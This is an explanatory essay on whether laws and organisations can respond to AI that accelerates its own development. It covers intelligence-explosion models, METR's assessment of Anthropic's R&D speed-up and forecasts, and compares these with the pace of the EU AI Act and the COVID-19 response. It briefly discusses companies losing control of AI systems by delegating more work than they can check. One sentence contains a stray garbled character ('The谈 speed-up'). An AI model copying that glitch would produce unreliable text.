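# Can humans prepare for AI that improves faster than institutions can respond?

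## What does the question mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the research and engineering that produces their successors. If this shortens the time between generations of systems, legislatures, agencies, companies and ordinary people may still be reacting to one generation when the next arrives. Writers have discussed versions of this problem since the 1960s, mostly under the name "technological singularity", a point at which machine intelligence drives change so fast or so far that people cannot foresee or follow it. The policy paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls preparation an urgent priority for governments. Its co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Writers use the word "singularity" for quite different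 things, so there is less agreement on what exactly to prepare for.

### Three meanings of singularity

The oldest idea behind the question comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), an essay by the British statistician I. J. Good that later authors usually date to 1965. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. His argument doesn't establish how long each round of design takes, and whether institutions can respond in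 time depends on that.

Good said the machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) includes this condition, but people often leave it out. It is missing from the quotations in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) and in organism.earth's page of excerpts, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. If the question is about Good's explosion, preparing mostly means solving the problem of control before the first such machine exists, because afterwards its builders depend on its cooperation.

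Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, accepted the idea of runaway improvement but emphasized how it would limit prediction. He argued that humans outpaced natural selection because they can try things out in their heads instead of waiting for the world to test them. Machines that ran such trials even faster would leave people roughly where animals are now. He therefore described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had encountered the problem early, because those who extrapolated carefully kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". People can still influence how the change begins. Vinge compared it to an avalanche, which small things set off, though he admitted that the right nudge may not be clear. If he is right about prediction, nobody can plan in detail for life after the singularity,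 which some take as an objection to preparing at all. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil describes a coming period of technological change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He attributes this change to a long exponential trend in information technology and places the present near the "knee" of the curve, where it turns from nearly flat to nearly vertical. In a later essay, *Reinventing humanity*, he expects the trend to end in a "merger of man and machine", with most human intelligence no longer biological. On this view, preparation has no single deadline. People prepare by adopting each technology as it arrives, and they keep pace with the machines by becoming partly machine. The merger would have to happen in time and reach more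 than a few people. Vinge, who also discussed amplifying human intelligence, passed on a reviewer's worry that doing it for individuals "creates a rather sinister elite".

It matters a great deal to institutions whether the doublings come at a steady rate or ever faster. A plain exponential multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so it has no real knee, and the place where it seems to bend depends on how one draws the axes. Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every year. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law will face systems four times as capable as those it set out to regulate, and the same will hold for each later law. Now suppose that each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The durations, 1 + 0.75 + 0.5625 years and so on, add up to four years, so on paper infinitely many doublings are over by the time the legislature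 finishes its second law. That cannot literally happen, and Chan and colleagues point out that such models break down at the limit because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. But well before the limit, an institution that coped with steady doubling would fall further behind with each attempt. An explosion in Good's sense could take this shape. Kurzweil's curve lies between the two. He holds that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, so the doublings also shorten, but never fast enough to fit infinitely many into a finite time.

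### Loops and generations

Chan and colleagues have since defined Good's idea of an intelligence explosion more precisely, as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Davidson and colleagues call any exact threshold for the speed of progress fairly arbitrary and decline to set one.

The process behind such rapid improvement is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. Some authors reserve the term for the complete loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) applies it to a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that nobody has reached this point and that it is not inevitable. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) mentions a weaker form that could run while people remain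 involved. It helps to check which form a speaker means, because the claims that recursive self-improvement "has begun" and "has not begun" can both be true if the first refers to the weaker form and the second to the complete loop.

Automated AI research is the wider term. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, defines it as any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development, up to full automation, where AI systems drive the entire process. Pistillo and colleagues cite a scale of six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. They also separate three functions that a company can hand over to AI: doing the work, reviewing the work, and making decisions such as which experiments to run or whether to release a model. Of these, decision-making had moved least towards AI by late 2026. The distinction is useful because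 a company could automate nearly all of its coding and still have people make the decisions, or keep its staff working while AI makes the important decisions.

None of this guarantees an explosion. Progress can stay steady even with the loop running, if each improvement takes more effort than the last or if experiments have to wait for scarce computing power. Some dangers also don't require an explosion. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a company could lose control of its AI systems at the present pace of progress by delegating more than it can check.

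The pace of the loop depends on how long each generation takes. People sometimes measure generations by capability, as in the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a jump of that size has taken about a thousandfold increase in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software that runs on it. For institutions, time is the better measure. By that measure, a generation is the time between one frontier system (one of the most capable at its time) and its replacement. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months, and that smaller improvements to an existing model take much less. Better chips take many months to come into use and new chip factories take years, so fast generations must come mainly from software. The public sees each generation late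 because companies tend to use a new model in their own research before they release it.

### What an institution has to do

In this question, "institutions" can mean both a society's rules and the organisations that operate under them, as it does in everyday speech. Economists often follow Douglass North in using the word only for the rules. The institution that has to respond may be a statute, the ministry that drafts it, a court, a school system, or the safety committee inside an AI company. Its response time runs from the first sign of a change until an effective measure is in force.

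Toner and colleagues write that faster AI progress would make it harder for people to "notice, understand, and intervene". Intervening takes several steps that can fail separately, so it helps to divide a response into five stages: noticing, understanding, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision and enforcing it.

Noticing requires that someone with a duty to act learns of the change. The workshop participants considered a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside them. Understanding requires some agreement about what the signs mean, which may be harder. The participants disagreed about whether AI progress would accelerate or level off. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the matter, because the camps start from different assumptions about how AI research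 works.

Deciding means choosing a measure and having the authority to choose it. Deciding hastily carries risks. Chan and colleagues note that a badly designed power to slow AI research could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. Carrying out the measure often involves physical work, where AI helps less. In Chan and colleagues' example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Enforcing the measure means checking that companies or states comply, and acting if they do not.

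Suppose the five stages take six, six, twelve, nine and three months, or three years in total, and a new generation of AI arrives every six months. Six generations will pass before the measure works. If the legislature halves its twelve months, the total falls to thirty months, which saves one generation. But if developers meanwhile shorten a generation to three months, ten will pass instead of five, and the institution will be further behind than before its reform. Pistillo and colleagues use Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps that stay slow limit the gain from speeding up the rest, to explain why companies will want to remove people from AI research. The rule also applies to a government that speeds up drafting but not inspection.

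### Older accounts of the same gap

Sociologists and lawyers described this mismatch long before there were AI systems to regulate. The American sociologist William Ogburn named it cultural lag in *Social Change* (1922). He separated material culture, such as tools and machines, from the laws, customs and beliefs through which people adjust to it, and argued that material culture usually changes first. One of his examples was industrial accidents in the United States. Factory machinery injured workers in large numbers from about 1870, but the states kept older rules on employers' liability until they began to pass compensation laws around 1910. The lag Ogburn described eventually ends. Harm accumulates, and then the law catches up with factories that have not changed beyond recognition in the meantime. AI may have changed again by the time the law responds, so the gap may not close. Ogburn's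 idea also presumes agreement on what a good adjustment would look like. If courts refused to adopt AI, one observer might call it a lag and another might call it sound judgement.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem more precisely in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can still change it easily, but they do not yet know its harmful effects. He recalled that a British royal commission of the early 1900s had thought dust from untarred roads was the most serious problem of the motor car. By the time people know the harms, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct and keeping options open while learning, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. Rapid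 AI progress shortens the period in which people know enough to act and can still do so easily. It does not necessarily eliminate that period, because a technology becomes entrenched by spreading through an economy, not by existing in a laboratory.

In law, this concern is known as the pacing problem, meaning that technology tends to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it. The American legal scholar Gary Marchant edited a 2011 book on it, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Statutes tend to describe a technology as it stood when legislators wrote them, and the bodies that might revise them have become slow. The similar phrase "pacing the frontier" instead means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI.

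### Preparing, adapting, and what would count as success

Preparing means acting before a change, and adapting means acting during or after it. The two overlap because much good preparation makes later adaptation quicker, as when officials write an emergency plan before they need it. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to put measures in place in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. They add that legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish. How much can be left to adaptation depends on how AI develops. Anthropic describes a scenario in which AI capabilities stall near their present level while their use spreads. It expects that this would give governments and societies the most time to adapt, but thinks it unlikely.

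"Before the change" is also ambiguous, because by late 2026 the change had no single date. AI systems already did much of the coding at the leading companies, so it was too late to prepare before the automation of AI research began. People could still prepare before that research was fully automated, or before a particular danger emerged, such as AI that helps a novice make a biological weapon.

Preparation can succeed to different degrees. The minimum standard is that people avoid irreversible harm, which includes human extinction, permanent loss of control over AI systems, and deaths on a large scale. A more demanding standard is that people keep the power to correct their mistakes. They can still find out what AI systems are doing, shut one down, repeal a bad law and remove the government that passed it. The danger here is lock-in, in which an early decision or distribution of power becomes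 very hard to reverse. The most demanding standard is that the gains, from new medicines to higher incomes, reach most people and not only the owners of the technology. It would be unreasonable to also require institutions to foresee each generation of AI and have a finished rule ready, since they have not managed that for slower technologies.

A society can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. A government might prevent a catastrophe by giving a few officials control of all advanced AI, but leave nobody able to correct those officials. Or a country might pay every citizen a generous share of what AI earns while running its hospitals and power grid on systems its engineers no longer understand.

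## How fast is AI improving, and is AI speeding it up?

By November 2026, outside assessors had seen evidence that AI was speeding up AI development at one company, Anthropic, but the public could not check most of that evidence.

### How the loop works

The loop starts when a company's researchers do more research each month by using a model to write code, run experiments and analyse results. Some of that research improves the company's software, meaning here everything except the chips: the model's structure, training method, data and surrounding tools. With better software, the company can use the same chips to produce a more capable model or run more copies of an equally capable one. The researchers then use the new model to do still more research. Diminishing returns work against this, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more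 work. The loop accelerates only if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines the extreme case, in which AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. In the simplest model of this case, the outcome depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. The model also assumes that software twice as good does research twice as fast, so each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

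Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months and r is 1.5. The next doubling needs about 1.59 times as much research (2 to the power 1/1.5), but the work goes twice as fast, so it takes about 21% less time (1.59/2). Successive doublings take 6, 4.8, 3.8 and 3 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 29 months. If r is 0.7, the next doubling needs about 2.69 times as much research, so even with the work going twice as fast, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before. At r = 1 the two effects cancel out and every doubling takes 6 months. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take about 26 months at r = 1.5, five years at r = 1 and nearly 27 years at r = 0.7.

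Eth and Davidson estimate whether r is above 1 by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software has improved faster, r is above 1. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for some of that. They settle on a halving time of about 6 months for both training and running models. At that rate, software becomes four times as efficient each year, so r is above 1 if research effort has grown less than fourfold a year. Measuring effort by the number of human researchers, they conclude that software has probably grown faster and that the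 loop would therefore accelerate.

That conclusion could be wrong in either direction. Efficiency figures leave out new abilities, which Eth and Davidson think may matter more than efficiency, and counting them would raise r. But researchers also had far more computing power for experiments each year, so a headcount understates research effort, and correcting for that would lower r. The value of r could also change over time. Eth and Davidson cite a study of all kinds of algorithms in which close to half of the classes had practically no efficiency gains over several decades.

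### Computing power and experiments

The simple model ignores the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, doubling the number of automated researchers on the same chips multiplies research output by only about 1.41, the square root of 2. At r = 1.5, the next doubling still needs 1.59 times as much research as the last, so it takes about 12% longer. Progress therefore slows at a value of r that produced an explosion in the simple model, and r would have to exceed 2 to restore the explosion.

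Forethought treats limited compute for experiments as one of two major obstacles. Eth and Davidson respond that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. The other obstacle is training time. In the example with r = 1.5, the fifth doubling would take 2.4 months, less than the three months that Davidson and colleagues estimate for training a new leading model. Efficiency gains can shorten a training run, but a company that uses a gain this way cannot also use it to train a stronger model. Eth and Davidson expect both obstacles to slow progress but not necessarily prevent an explosion.

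They also expect full automation to start with a jump in the pace of progress. A company could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers, so the first doublings could each take much less than 6 months. Even with r below 1, progress could be very fast for a while before it slowed. An institution that takes three years to respond may find a burst that fades after one year as hard to handle as one that continues.

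### What Anthropic reports about its own automation

Companies in late 2026 were still some way from full automation, but Anthropic's reported use of AI for coding had grown quickly. The company said in June 2026 that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its products and tools. By November the share was above 90%, according to the Korea Times opinion article *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code as in earlier years. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity and are a poor guide to quality.

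Other measures come closer to research. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Opus 4 made the code run at about three times its original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. On the hardest and least-specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the share of research work that Claude did from end to end under human supervision rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter in August. Anthropic produced all of these figures, nobody had audited them, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

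They also measure only activity. If experiments have to wait for chips, or if people still have to decide which of ten results matters, writing eight times as much code may speed up the next model only slightly. Testing whether AI is speeding up its own development requires measuring how quickly the models themselves improve.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, worked inside Anthropic to assess how much the company's AI research and development was speeding up. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR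 took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of what Anthropic shared. It includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- records of training efficiency and computing power
- headcount, and which staff were responsible for which advances
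- internal surveys on how much AI helps each team
- counts of code, spending on AI agents, and documents on research that Claude had done autonomously

METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small number of items that it considered too sensitive.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (published by the research group Epoch AI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating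 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported some disagreement within the team.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three of these unreleased generations, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October.

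METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but called this guess very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. According to Rodriguez, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The start coincided with Claude becoming able to write code on its own for hours at a time. Staff told METR that AI sped up research mostly by assisting people, with some signs that its autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

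The result varies with the method used. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and a figure of only 1.4 when METR included the models of all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. However, some growth rates had recently increased again, so an average for the year would understate the latest pace.

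Outsiders cannot examine most of the reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and, METR wrote, redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine the redacted evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying that an exact account of the causes would be commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. In the same statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

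A factor of 2 is also a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. In August Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than 2. Rodriguez says METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. In a separate paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the main threshold. Rodriguez says the company reported crossing it in a later filing. The data had an error range of 1.5 to 2.8, too wide to show exactly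 when progress passed 2.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In a post on her own blog, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates the increase needed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Models improve because companies add computing power and improve their software. If computing power grows no faster than before, software must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. If software research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, labour must increase by the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra puts the necessary increase at about 10 times, with wide uncertainty.

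Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal Slack polls, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered these polls very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought and because individual gains do not produce an equal gain for the company.

A more cautious estimate starts from the amount of code researchers merge. In July Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that eight times as much merged code implies that a researcher's total output has more than doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed. If the true gain is 2 to 3 times, and software and computing power contribute equally to progress, then on Cotra's other assumptions overall progress would be only about 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. So either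 researchers have become about ten times as productive, or AI explains much less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or labour counts for more in AI research, compared with experiments, than Cotra assumes, and the public evidence does not settle which.

### The case against an explosion

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the benchmark scores differently. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as fast as before, according to Rodriguez. (METR's figure for all developers is also 1.4, but was calculated differently.) The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. That may be true, but readers cannot check the redacted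 evidence. The economist Karthik Tadepalli provides somewhat better support. He tested the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by what he found.

The public Epoch index also shows no clear new acceleration. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, at a roughly steady pace. Frequent releases can look like fast progress, so checking for a change of pace takes care. In an analysis that predates METR's report, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, including a straight line, to four versions of the data, one of which smooths out the gaps between record-setting models. Public scores exclude the unreleased models in METR's data, but they cover the whole industry. The best public score could rise steadily while one company speeds up from behind, until that company takes the lead. If Anthropic keeps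 up its pace once it is in the lead, the index should rise faster as the company releases its newer models. If the index keeps rising at the same rate through 2027, METR's result will look more like a company catching up.

Higher spending is another possible cause. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that much of the acceleration probably happened because inputs such as spending grew faster than before. They did not settle what share of the improvement was due to AI. METR's finding on training compute addresses only part of the spending explanation, because money also buys staff, data and experiments. An acceleration that depends on spending ends when spending stops growing, but one driven by AI improving AI could sustain itself.

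Ramez Naam, a technology writer, published that essay after METR's report. He makes a broader argument against the forecasts, which is that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while actual research is messy. OpenAI published data in September and November on how often its AI systems completed real tasks of different lengths inside the company, and Google released a similar chart. Naam reads the data as showing that the systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the Epoch index and on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, are 33 times his OpenAI figure and 41 times his Google figure.

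Some of the gap is unsurprising, because METR times its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Naam also concedes that steady exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. He relies more on the trend between June and October, when the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of an intelligence explosion, had projected.

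Naam's evidence counts more against full automation than against METR's result. A model that fails at most long tasks cannot yet run a research programme, but it can still speed up people who check its work and discard the failures. Staff told METR that AI was helping them in much this way, and one Anthropic researcher credited promising finds to the ease of giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. Full automation requires AI systems that can complete long, unclear projects on their own, and OpenAI's and Google's data are more relevant to whether they can. The two bodies of evidence do not test each other directly, because OpenAI's and Google's data come from different companies than METR's. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less than OpenAI about how its AI systems perform on real work.

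Even a confirmed doubling in the pace of progress would not be an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising, as it does in the simple model when r is above 1, and one year of data cannot distinguish that from a single doubling followed by steady progress. METR saw no bottleneck in computing power, data or ideas that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

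### Forecasts after the report

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, brought its forecast dates forward within a week. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's numbers imply progress at 1.9 times the historical pace, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase. AI alone would therefore raise the pace to about 1.7 times the historical one, which put actual progress five months ahead of the group's scenario. The谈 speed-up surprised them because, less than three months before, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of one that large by November 2026.

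The forecasters now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who has the earliest dates in the group, had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

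Lifland and colleagues estimate that the milestone comes between July and September 2027 if the recent pace continues without speeding up further. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that reproduce the 1.7, has a median of February 2027, and it gives later dates if the runs must also show only a modest speed-up in May. The methods are less independent than they look, because most of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's numbers, and if Ord is right about the jump, most of the dates would become later together. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion.

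The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also changed his forecast after METR's report. According to thezvi, he had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but after the report he said he had been seriously wrong. He now thinks it much more likely that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will arrive within one to two years. Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance that companies build it within the next year. OpenAI's published goal is to have an AI system that can do its own research on deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

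## How quickly have institutions and societies responded to new technology?

Laws on new technology have usually taken years, and societies have needed decades to adjust. A few responses took only weeks or months, mostly where people had done much of the work beforehand.

### The AI Act and the models it covers

The European Union's AI Act is a good case to measure because its dates are public. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024), the Commission proposed the law in April 2021, the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, though most of its duties start later. The table below takes its dates from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and adds an estimate of how often the world's most capable AI model changes in the meantime.

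| What applies | Date | Years since the proposal | New leading models since August 2024 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3.3 | 0 |
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 4.3 | 7 |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | 5.3 | 15 |
| Duties for most high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | 6.6 | 25 |
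| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 7.3 | 30 |

Epoch AI found that 17 models in turn held the top score on its Capabilities Index between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, and no later model led for even 100 days. If the lead keeps changing about every seven weeks, it will have changed about 25 times between the EU AI Act's entry into force and the start of its main duties for high-risk systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the lead when the Act entered into force. When the duties for general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) began a year later, OpenAI's o3-pro was in the lead, and GPT-5 replaced it after five days. The Commission could not enforce those duties for another year.

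The number of leaders exaggerates how much changed. Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and it ranks the models in hindsight. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says that competition has become fiercer and that each new leader improves on the last by less than before. The scores are a better guide. If the best score keeps rising by about 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since September 2024, it will gain about 47 points between August 2024 and December 2027. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship at the time, scored 32 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which led in June 2026. By either measure, the high-risk duties will first apply to systems far more capable than any that existed when legislators passed the law.

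The EU's AI Act can still be useful as models change, because its high-risk duties mostly concern uses of AI. A sensible rule about checking an automated loan decision may stay sensible through 25 models. A new kind of system that the drafters did not have in mind is harder to handle, and one appeared during the negotiations. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators worked out most of the rules for them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They could add these rules easily because the law was not yet final. If ChatGPT had appeared two years later, the EU would have needed to amend a finished law.

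The EU amended the AI Act much faster than it had made it, at least when the amendment postponed duties. The duties for most high-risk uses were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. These uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the amendments applying from 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, with a further year's delay for AI inside regulated products. The postponement took about eight months, roughly a fifth of the time the original law took. The same package also bans AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes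 without consent or child sexual abuse material, with effect from December 2026. So the EU can also make a new prohibition within about a year when it is narrow and few people will defend the practice.

Technical standards, which spell out how companies can meet such duties, have been no quicker. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, includes comments from Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. He praised an international standard for managing AI risk but said that the four to five years it took to develop were far too long. Another participant in the same discussions regretted that at least five years of talks had produced no agreement on the right model of governance.

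All of these figures understate the response time because they count from the proposal, which is a late step. The Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and had noticed the issue before then. The main high-risk duties take effect almost eight years after the white paper.

### The vaccines and laws of 2020

Institutions moved much faster during the COVID-19 pandemic. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Britain authorised the first vaccine based on it, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, and the United States followed on 11 December. Vaccines had normally taken many years to develop. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, often cited as the previous record, took about four.

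The eleven months somewhat understate how long the work took, because much of it was done before the virus appeared. Researchers had experimented with messenger RNA, the molecule that these vaccines use to carry instructions into cells, since around 1990. Others had studied two related coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, and had learned which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. Since 2004, American law had let regulators authorise unproven medicines in an emergency. Governments also paid manufacturers to build up production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies could overlap stages of testing that they would normally run in sequence. The virus was also so widespread that the trials soon had enough infections to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated participants.

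Designing the vaccine took very little of the eleven months. The American company Moderna settled on its design two days after the sequence came out, so even an AI system that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only two days. Testing and manufacturing took most of the rest, and some went on procedure. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They suggest this may be partly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. After authorisation, vaccines were slow to reach low-income countries, where fewer than one in ten people had received a dose by the end of 2021.

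Emergency economic laws were faster still. The World Health Organization described COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and 16 days later the American president signed the CARES Act, a package worth about $2.2 trillion. On 20 March the British government promised to pay most of the wages of furloughed workers, and employers could claim the money a month later. Both governments mostly sent money through existing channels, such as tax records and company payrolls. American unemployment offices, many of which relied on decades-old software, had more trouble, and many people waited weeks for benefits. Haste also made fraud easier, and fraudulent claims cost the American unemployment programmes an estimated $100 billion or more.

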